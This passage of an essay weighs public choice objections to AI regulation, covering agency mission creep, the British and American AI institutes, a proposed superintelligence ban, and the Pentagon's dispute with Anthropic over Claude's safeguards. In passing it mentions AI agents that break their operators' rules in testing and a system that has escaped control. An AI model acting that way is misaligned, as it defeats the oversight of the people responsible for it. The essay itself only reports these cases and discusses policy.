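### What the argument predicts

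A critic of AI regulation can use this evidence about voters to argue that politicians who neglect levees will probably neglect an AI agency too, leaving it short of money and expertise until a disaster prompts them to pass a hasty law. But anyone who accepts this argument must also expect too little protection unless the incentives change. Voters reward precautions against remote catastrophes least, so the evidence does not support the fear that legislators, without outside pressure, will steadily add more and more of them to AI. Heavy regulation in quiet times is more likely to come from organised groups with something to gain, such as professions threatened by AI.

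Voters may not always be indifferent to preparedness. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote in participating counties rose by 1.9 percentage points relative to other counties. They call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the areas it had helped to prepare.

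A disaster elsewhere can also create support for protection that experts have already called for. In January 2005 experts described the levees in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Hurricane Katrina struck that August. The following year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect, 67% voted in favor.

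## Do safety agencies stay within their mandates?

Legislators often respond to a disaster by creating an agency, which keeps its staff, budget and legal powers after the public loses interest. Critics of AI regulation fear mission creep, the spread of an agency's work beyond its original purpose. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* argues for preventing the "governance machinery" around AI from becoming established at all, which is urgent only if it would be hard to remove later.

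### The ratchet

The best-known reason to expect agencies to outgrow their mandates is the "ratchet effect", which the economic historian Robert Higgs described in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his account, government grows at its usual pace until a war or depression, when the public demands action and officials raise taxes, create agencies and impose controls. Afterward, government shrinks only part of the way back, then grows again along a higher path than before.

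American federal spending followed this pattern around the First World War, rising from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then falling to $2.9 billion in 1925. Prices rose by roughly 60% between 1916 and 1925, so real spending in 1925 was still about two and a half times its 1916 level. But much of the increase paid for veterans and interest on the war debt, which gave officials no new authority.

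Higgs cares more about government authority than spending, and he gives several reasons why authority gained in an emergency lasts. Emergency programmes create constituencies that defend them, as farmers have defended the price supports of the 1930s. Courts also set precedents. In 1921 the Supreme Court upheld rent controls that Congress had imposed in Washington, D.C., because of the First World War, and in 1934 it cited that decision when it let Minnesota postpone mortgage foreclosures. Most important for Higgs, people who have lived under emergency controls come to regard them as normal. *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who thought a society could never simply drop an experiment once it had begun. But experience can also discredit a power, as it did when the United States gave up conscription in 1973, after Vietnam.

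Higgs's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the ratchet to opportunists inside and outside government, who use each phase of a crisis to get the agencies, laws and court decisions they want. Hanke and Higgs's *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (2001) warned that such people were at work again after the attacks of 11 September. A year later Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which still exists.

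### Do officials want bigger agencies?

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a government bureau has reason to seek a larger budget even without a crisis, because it brings more staff and prestige. The legislature knows what the bureau's work is worth but not how little it could cost, so the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it budget request.

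Suppose an agency can test AI models for $1 million each. The first test is worth $1.5 million to the legislature, and each further test is worth $5,000 less than the one before. The legislature should stop at 100 tests, which cost $100 million and are worth about $125 million. But the agency offers 200 tests or none. The 200 tests cost $200 million and are worth slightly more than that, so the legislature accepts. The agency is now twice the size it should be, and the second hundred tests cost $100 million but are worth only about $75 million.

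The main criticism of this model is that officials do not keep the budget for themselves, and many care more about other things. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often prefer autonomy to a larger budget, meaning a clear task that no rival agency shares and few outsiders interfere with. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of narcotics work. Other officials want a quiet life. Niskanen later accepted that bureaus seek money beyond what their work requires, rather than the largest possible total budget.

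An AI regulator that wanted autonomy would probably avoid arguments about jobs or political bias. One that wanted to avoid trouble might make either of two mistakes that Niskanen's model does not predict. It might approve AI models too easily, to prevent fights with their developers, or too slowly, to escape blame for an accident.

### What the tests found

Researchers have found the ratchet in some places. Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) found that global wars left lasting increases in public spending and taxes in Britain, France, Japan and the United States, while smaller wars mostly did not.

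Bjørnskov and Rode studied economic crises in 68 countries with Western political institutions between 1975 and 2010, using indicators of government size and regulation. They found that crises led to more intervention under centrist and left-wing governments. The later version of their study, *And Yet It Grows*, adds one country and five years of data. It finds some evidence that crisis policies become permanent, but describes earlier cross-country results as mixed.

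In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes found little evidence that crises lead to reform in general. Right-wing governments tended to increase economic freedom after high inflation, the opposite of a ratchet toward more government. In 25 rich countries between 1975 and 2008, crises tended to bring freer product markets but heavier regulation of finance.

These studies mostly concern recessions and whole governments, so they provide little evidence about a single safety agency. But they suggest that what happens after a crisis depends a good deal on who holds office.

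### Agencies that died

Congress has also abolished agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. According to a column in Townhall, in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a large national airline). Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board closed at the start of 1985. Its chairman in 1977 and 1978, the economist Alfred Kahn, had campaigned for deregulation, contrary to Niskanen's model of how bureau heads behave.

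The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and later trucks, lasted from 1887 until the end of 1995. A smaller board took over its remaining duties. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972 to advise Congress on science and technology, also closed in 1995. It had no power over any company and cost about $22 million a year, but a new Republican majority wanted to show that it could cut Congress's own spending. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

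Many federal agencies last for decades, but many others are abolished. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that of 175 federal organisations operating in 1923, 148 still existed 50 years later. But David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover made termination more likely. The results are compatible because Kaufman started with organisations that had already survived to 1923, while Lewis followed new ones from their creation.

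### Three meanings of mission creep

"Mission creep" can mean that an agency gains powers, covers more subjects or changes its purpose, and all three happened to the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created the commission to stop railways from overcharging farmers and merchants. In 1906 Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates and extended its authority to oil pipelines, and in 1935 Congress added trucks. By the middle of the century the commission was protecting the industry from competition by keeping prices up and new truckers out.

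If an agency gains more power over the original danger, that is not necessarily a failure, since the first law may have been too weak. Expansion into new subjects is more worrying, because it diverts staff from the original danger and gives more industries a reason to capture the agency. A change of purpose can be worst for safety, because the agency may look healthy from outside, with its budget and powers intact, when nobody is doing the job it was created for.

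### Britain's institute

The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour came to power. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the new remit covered only harms that people commit, namely fraud, child sexual abuse, hacking and attacks with biological weapons. It excluded bias and free speech. The Center, an American advocacy group, feared that the institute would neglect systems that malfunction or deceive their operators.

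That fear has mostly not come true. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, and has also studied how well AI systems persuade people.

Its budget has grown too. Mint's *AI oversight* puts it at about £66 million a year and calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. This fits the expansion phase of Higgs's ratchet, but it is too early to know how much of the funding will remain once people are less alarmed.

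The AI Security Institute lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, in September 2026, though she remained as vice-chair. It has not gained legal powers to match its budget. It describes itself as a research directorate of a ministry, and it relies on developers to let it test their models.

### America's centre

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

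In autumn 2026 the US center for AI safety became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in November the center was receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also reports that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

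Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff at the US AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre lost independence either way, but nobody has yet shown that the White House altered a finding.

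The centre still does some useful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre helped the company Scale AI develop a 600-question test of whether AI models give dangerous help with chemistry. The centre also worked with two security agencies to write ten practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these practices are voluntary. The White House's framework for testing advanced models is also voluntary. In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reported in August that the government had announced that the framework was final without publishing it.

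Neither body has steadily gained power. New governments redirected both, and the American one also appears underfunded. Higgs could reply, correctly, that a government hostile to AI regulation renamed the American centre twice but did not abolish it. However, a centre that survives on $10 million a year is a weak example of the growth in government power he describes.

### A department to enforce a ban

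On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much larger expansion of power, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and require developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, says the department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

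Much of the room for mission creep in Senator Sanders's AI bill comes from its definition of superintelligence. According to the summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the definition includes systems that developers could "easily" modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Officials who interpret "easily" and "broad" loosely could ban models that most people would not call superintelligent.

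The bill would also pause advanced development until the department was running and had set its rules. Officials who wanted to keep the pause, the strictest rule, in force would only have to work slowly. If Congress underfunded the department, it could prolong the pause instead of ending it. AI companies would therefore have a reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator, at least until it began approving models.

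The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds in the Republican Congress, and unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Two days after the November elections, Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with two Senate races and 25 House races undecided. Even if Democrats won all of those, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives, fewer than the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto from Trump if everyone voted.

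### Trump's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of existing officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's reported charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorised the task force.

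Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, but the announcement did not create a licence for the Force to grant or refuse. It also gave the Force two purposes, keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans, which may conflict. Clayton treats the first as a means to the second, arguing that "The risk of not being first is high". If he is wrong, the Force could do what Trump asked and leave people less safe.

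A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its jobs include coordinating AI prosecutions and lawsuits, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". At its request, prosecutors should notify it before seeking charges in AI cases. It also takes over the work of a task force the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

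This redistributes control over existing powers within the government, though a critic could call it bureaucratic growth because one announcement led to a second body within nine days. Someone worried about dangerous models might reasonably object that part of this arrangement exists to remove restrictions on developers.

### Too much agency or too little?

Supporters of regulation can therefore reply that neglect and political control of a safety body may be a greater danger than the body's own overreach. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. The American centre's lack of a director and its unpublished reports support her concern. They do not refute Higgs's concern, because no AI safety agency yet has the kind of power that he expects to be hard to take back.

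Some evidence would help to tell the two dangers apart:

| What to watch | Sign of expansion | Sign of starvation or redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Budget several years after an incident | Stays well above its earlier trend | Falls back, or senior posts stay empty |
| Legal powers | Emergency powers outlast the danger that justified them | Testing stays voluntary, or officials do not use their powers |
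| Subjects | Staff move into disputes far from catastrophic risk | Ministers remove dangers from the remit |
| Findings | The agency exaggerates threats when it asks for money | Political staff delay or rewrite reports |

An agency can expand beyond its mandate and neglect it at the same time. Suppose an agency grows from 100 employees to 300 by taking on copyright and chatbot politeness, while its team testing for dangerous capabilities shrinks from 60 people to 40. A critic of big government will focus on the agency's growth, and a safety campaigner on the cuts to testing. A sunset clause, which ends an agency unless the legislature renews it, would help limit the expansion but could easily make the neglect of testing worse.

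## Can government power over AI increase the danger?

Governments buy AI and fight wars with it, and they may use powers they gained in the name of safety to build, seize or direct the systems that safety campaigners fear. A government that wants dangerous AI for itself could leave people worse off than before, whereas a neglected safety agency leaves them about as exposed to AI as they were. This objection is therefore harder to dismiss than complaints about waste or delay.

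### Three routes to more danger

Military competition between governments can increase the danger from AI. Suppose two rival governments can each put an AI system in charge of air defences now, with a 5% chance of a disastrous error, or spend a year on tests that cut the chance to 1%. Both would be safer if both waited. But if a year's lead might win a war, each will hurry in case the other does, and the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 2% to nearly 10%. A civilian regulator may have no power to stop them, because legislators often exempt the armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

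AI could also help a government control its own citizens. Rulers have always needed many people to watch and coerce everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI can do much of the watching and could do some of the coercing. Amodei points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the American government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. A safety agency could make this easier if it required developers to report what their users were doing.

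Safety rules can also concentrate AI in a few companies that the state can command. If a strict licence reduces the number of frontier developers from six to two, it becomes easier for inspectors to monitor their sites, but also for a president to pressure their executives. Yudkowsky's plan to gather the chips in a limited number of datacentres has the same drawback, because whoever seized those sites would control most of the world's advanced AI.

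### The nuclear comparison

Maxwell Tabarrok compares AI with nuclear technology. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while they raced each other to build bombs. He argues that if they treat AI the same way, they will hold back the useful systems and build the most dangerous ones themselves.

He is right that governments built the bombs. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and no company would have made them without a government to pay. The US Atomic Energy Commission both produced the country's warheads and oversaw its civilian nuclear industry until Congress split up the agency in 1974.

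But the restrictions on civilian power did not cause the arms race. The American arsenal peaked in 1967, at about 31,000 warheads, and most of the rules that slowed reactor building came later. Some limits on civilian technology also made weapons harder to get. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries responded by tightening their controls.

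Governments also restrained each other. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the others promised not to build any and let inspectors check their nuclear sites. The world's stockpile has fallen to about 12,000 warheads. Treaties were not the only cause, since the Cold War also ended and many countries rely on American weapons for protection. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. The two superpowers agreed to limit their arsenals only after each could destroy the other, and limits on AI would come too late if a system had already escaped control.

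Nuclear technology is also easier than AI to divide into civilian and military parts. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. But the same AI model can help both a hospital and an army. A limit on model size would therefore hold back both, unless it exempted the military. With that exemption, Tabarrok's comparison would be much more accurate.

### Huemer's hard case

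The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer does not trust governments with nuclear weapons. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he complains that people laugh off the fact that an American president controls about 4,000 of them and may legally launch a first strike at any time. Yet he thinks existential risk provides an argument for "a pretty intrusive state", and that libertarians will find this argument hard to answer.

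Huemer observes that technology lets people do more at lower cost, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, he argues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, perhaps by using a cheap device to design a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. His argument assumes only that people differ, not that they are wicked. If just one person in a billion wanted to end the world, there would be eight. He roughly estimates that humanity could have 100 trillion future members, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

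Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not recognise them all in time. People could build defences, but attack is usually cheaper. Huemer cites Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, who told the Soviets that if they built missile defences, America would build more missiles. The third remedy is to monitor everybody all the time, especially government officials. Huemer calls this tyranny, partly to attract readers, and asks them to suggest a better idea.

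One reader replied with the public choice objection that the state is itself an existential risk, since states have ruined whole peoples. Huemer answered that this was "Certainly true" but didn't remove the danger from individuals. He finds the problem hard because any of eight billion people might destroy everyone if they aren't monitored, but a government that monitors them may become too strong for anyone to stop. He wants people to watch the officials too, but he doesn't explain how they would make a powerful government submit to this.

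Governments do not yet face this choice with AI. Training a frontier model takes huge datacentres, so a government can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. Epoch AI estimates that abilities spread from frontier models to models anyone can run in less than a year. If dangerous abilities keep spreading this way, watching a few companies will no longer be enough. A libertarian who accepts Huemer's argument therefore has some reason to prefer early limits on a few companies to later surveillance of everybody.

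### The narrow corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that people can lose their freedom to a state that is too strong or one that is too weak. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses its people, and the "absent Leviathan", a state unable to keep order or protect rights. It is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly favour one of them.

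Bullock and colleagues consider what would happen if AI matched or exceeded skilled adults at most mental work. A government could then analyse its citizens' activity in real time. But private groups could use thousands of AI agents to outcompete public institutions or even organise a coup. Bullock and colleagues also cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy because industrial workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress. By that reasoning, workers would lose much of their power over a government that could replace them with machines.

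The corridor is a metaphor and offers no way to measure how close a country is to either side, so legislators cannot use it to judge whether a particular licensing law goes too far. It is more useful for answering critics who treat every reduction in state power as a gain for liberty.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government tried to make Anthropic, an AI company, remove safeguards on the use of its model Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for the mass surveillance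 of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, and that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help with the research.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (or "war", as the administration calls it), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. He refused, and the government acted within days:

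| Power | What the government did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Threatened to compel Anthropic | Chose to exclude Anthropic instead |
| President's directive | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | California court ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's directive | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | California court ruled it unlawful |
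| Section 3252, a military procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | California court ruled it unlawful |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts | Appeals court in Washington upheld it, 2–1 |

Of the two supply chain laws, Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court therefore did not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

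The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the government's own papers support that finding. In his four-page memorandum justifying the exclusion, the official Emil Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

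The Pentagon still had a reasonable worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. An elected government should not need a company's permission in the middle of a battle. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Amodei had offered to help with the transfer.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that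 the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

### The state as customer and regulator

The Pentagon, as a customer, wanted Anthropic to remove two safeguards, whereas a regulator is supposed to make companies add them, and it used powers that no private customer has. The president who backed the Pentagon would also appoint the heads of most new AI agencies. If such an agency had been licensing models in February, it could have threatened all of Anthropic's sales, while the supply chain laws applied only to its government work, and few companies would have kept refusing under that threat.

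This is good evidence for the public choice objection. Several of the objection's supporters, including Dean Ball and the Cato Institute, filed briefs on Anthropic's side (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A government can also turn a company's safety warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes how a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

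The dispute also helps to explain why Anthropic's draft bill required officials to persuade a court before they could block a model. Here the government acted without first persuading a court. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the California court suspended the government actions challenged there within a month, but the final ruling took until August. A company with less money might not have lasted that long. But Mowshowitz's objection to leaving a dangerous model in use during a court case still applies.

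### Would governments do it anyway?

Supporters of safety rules can reply that the government needed no AI safety law to do any of this. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and the two supply chain laws in 2010 and 2018. The Pentagon was already using Claude and, according to Hegseth, had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Governments will pursue military AI with or without safety rules, so critics can blame the rules only for the danger they add. A licensing agency could add a lot, while a disclosure rule would probably add very little.

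Disclosure can even work against the state. Anthropic saw the documents behind its exclusion only after it sued and the government had to produce its records. Three watchdog groups have also sued over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology, under a law that requires many federal advisory committees to meet in public and have balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the panel's leaders work under Michael and include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. On 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records.

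The judge has not yet decided whether the panel broke the law, and the law has exemptions. Reporting duties on AI developers may also exclude classified work. But they can still make a secret project harder to hide, because a large training run needs chips, electricity and staff. A company that reports all its other large models will also have an obvious gap in its reports.

Leaving AI unregulated can also end in concentrated power. Suppose one company builds a system that improves itself faster than any competitor can follow. Its chief executive would then have more power than most governments, and voters could not remove him. A government that had left AI alone until then would probably seize the system in a hurry, and the president would decide how to use it under emergency powers written without AI in mind.

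## How should imperfect markets and imperfect governments be compared?

Leaving frontier AI unregulated could give one company enormous power, but regulating it could give a government too much. People who study only one of these dangers will tend to prefer the option that carries the other. The economist Harold Demsetz thought other economists often made this mistake, usually in favour of government.

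Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, complained that economists judged markets inefficient for falling short of an ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach", and economists now usually call it the nirvana fallacy. He wanted them to compare real institutions with each other.

Demsetz's main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, so government or another body that did not seek profit should pay for research. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this reasoning to a figure-skating judge who watches the first contestant and then awards the prize to the second without seeing her skate. Arrow mentioned some problems with government finance at the end of his paper, but Demsetz noted that they did not change Arrow's verdict on the market.

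Demsetz named three errors that the nirvana approach encourages:

- "The grass is always greener": people assume that the untried alternative works. Someone who sees AI companies racing each other, and takes it for granted that a licensing agency would slow them down, makes this error.
- "The free lunch": people ignore what the remedy costs. Some iron ore stays in the ground because digging it up costs more than it is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.
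- "People could be different": people blame an institution for human traits that would cause trouble in any institution. Arrow worried that inventors avoid risk, but politicians avoid it too. Demsetz thought they held back improvements to the postal service because laying off postal workers might cost them votes.

In a passage quoted in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz still allows people to use an ideal as a yardstick if they measure every practical alternative against it and choose the one that comes closest. An AI industry with no risk of catastrophe is a reasonable yardstick, but regulated and unregulated development will both fall short of it.

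### Cattle, smoke and eight billion neighbours

Ronald Coase had asked for the same kind of comparison nine years earlier, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He imagines a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer would destroy another $3 worth. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will keep the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, so he will again keep it only if it is worth more than that. The size of the herd does not depend on the law, as long as the two can bargain at no cost.

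In practice bargaining takes time and money, and when a factory's smoke drifts over a whole city, the residents can hardly each negotiate with the owner. Coase thought regulation was especially likely to improve matters in such cases. AI fits this description even better, since eight billion people cannot negotiate with a few developers, and most of those people don't know what they would be negotiating about.

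A Cato Institute article uses Coase's work to criticise the idea of market failure, objecting that economists count a trade as a missed opportunity even when it would be worthwhile only if bargaining were free. That is a good answer to someone who complains only that markets are imperfect. But a government may be able to protect people more cheaply than they could by bargaining, and the dispute is over whether it can do so against AI risks.

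Coase described regulators as fallible, subject to political pressure and free from competition, and he expected doing nothing would often be the best choice. He also believed that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation. But he added that this belief, even if correct, "does not tell us where the boundary line should be drawn". To find the line, economists would have to study how markets, firms and governments deal with harm in practice.

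### The fallacy on both sides

Demsetz's argument applies both to the claim that the state should regulate because markets fail and to the claim that it should keep out because governments fail. The first assumes an ideal regulator, or at least a good one, and the second assumes that the market's result is tolerable. Free-market writers mostly use the argument against the first claim.

*Quotation of the Day 1878* (2016), a post on the Cafe Hayek blog, makes the typical complaint that critics condemn markets for falling short of an imagined ideal, then assume that officials overcome ordinary human failings "by some miracle". Many people do reason that way, but the post doesn't compare any real market with any real government. Critics of AI regulation make the opposite mistake when they list government's failures and assume that competition will somehow deal with dangerous models.

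In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines a common version of that second mistake, the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows a country down much, and being ahead makes the country safer. He disputes the first assumption, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

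His attack on the second assumption is weaker. He says "well-designed" rules often help innovation, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But a legislature may not pass well-designed rules. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, draws the opposite lesson from the US National Environmental Policy Act. He says it exempts oil and gas projects but not solar and wind farms, so a law meant to protect the environment now obstructs clean energy. We can't tell from either example which kind of law Congress would write for AI.

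### Tabarrok, Kokotajlo and Ngo

Tabarrok's 2024 post on the forum LessWrong led to one of the most direct arguments about this comparison. Tabarrok accepts that AI companies impose large costs on other people and may move too fast. He argues that this problem does not by itself justify government involvement, because "We need a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve the incentives" of companies. He doubts that they can, because he thinks governments neglect distant dangers, compete with each other for weapons and favour organised groups.

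He also thinks politicians can misunderstand even a successful campaign. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI threatened the existence of humanity, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs.

Tabarrok's demand for evidence about regulators is sound, and it is the same argument Demsetz made against Arrow. But Tabarrok also concludes that government involvement would probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse. That conclusion requires a comparison with unregulated development, and he says much less about how that would turn out.

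Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized this gap. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but want to try it because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen without regulation. Other safety advocates also accept much of the case against government. Mowshowitz, for example, says in *AI #132 Part 2* that the Cato Institute's standard arguments against regulation are mostly correct in most contexts.

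Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Kokotajlo's form of argument, "we have to try", can justify almost anything if the alternative is bad enough. He quoted Scott Garrabrant's advice that people who think everything is doomed should avoid making a mess, because the best hope is that they are wrong. If they are, a drastic step could ruin a world that would have survived. Ngo feared that regulation strict enough for people who put the danger above 80% could cause a catastrophe, either because it led to totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. He added that he had seen hardly any writing on how regulatory capture might increase the danger.

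Ngo was describing a view some people held. Another commenter, Seth Herd, said many readers of the forum thought the situation so desperate that "merely rolling the dice to change anything would make sense", though he disagreed.

The commenter Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the AI policy people he talked to had considered how capture could make regulation harmful. Ngo answered that he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts, rather than brief brainstorming. Kokotajlo said he had often raised capture with Ngo, had probably called it the most likely outcome, and had seriously questioned whether their work was helping. Ngo's complaint was more justified in 2024 than it is now, since Metcalf has written about capture in AI safety and Laufer and colleagues have modelled how a weak rule can backfire.

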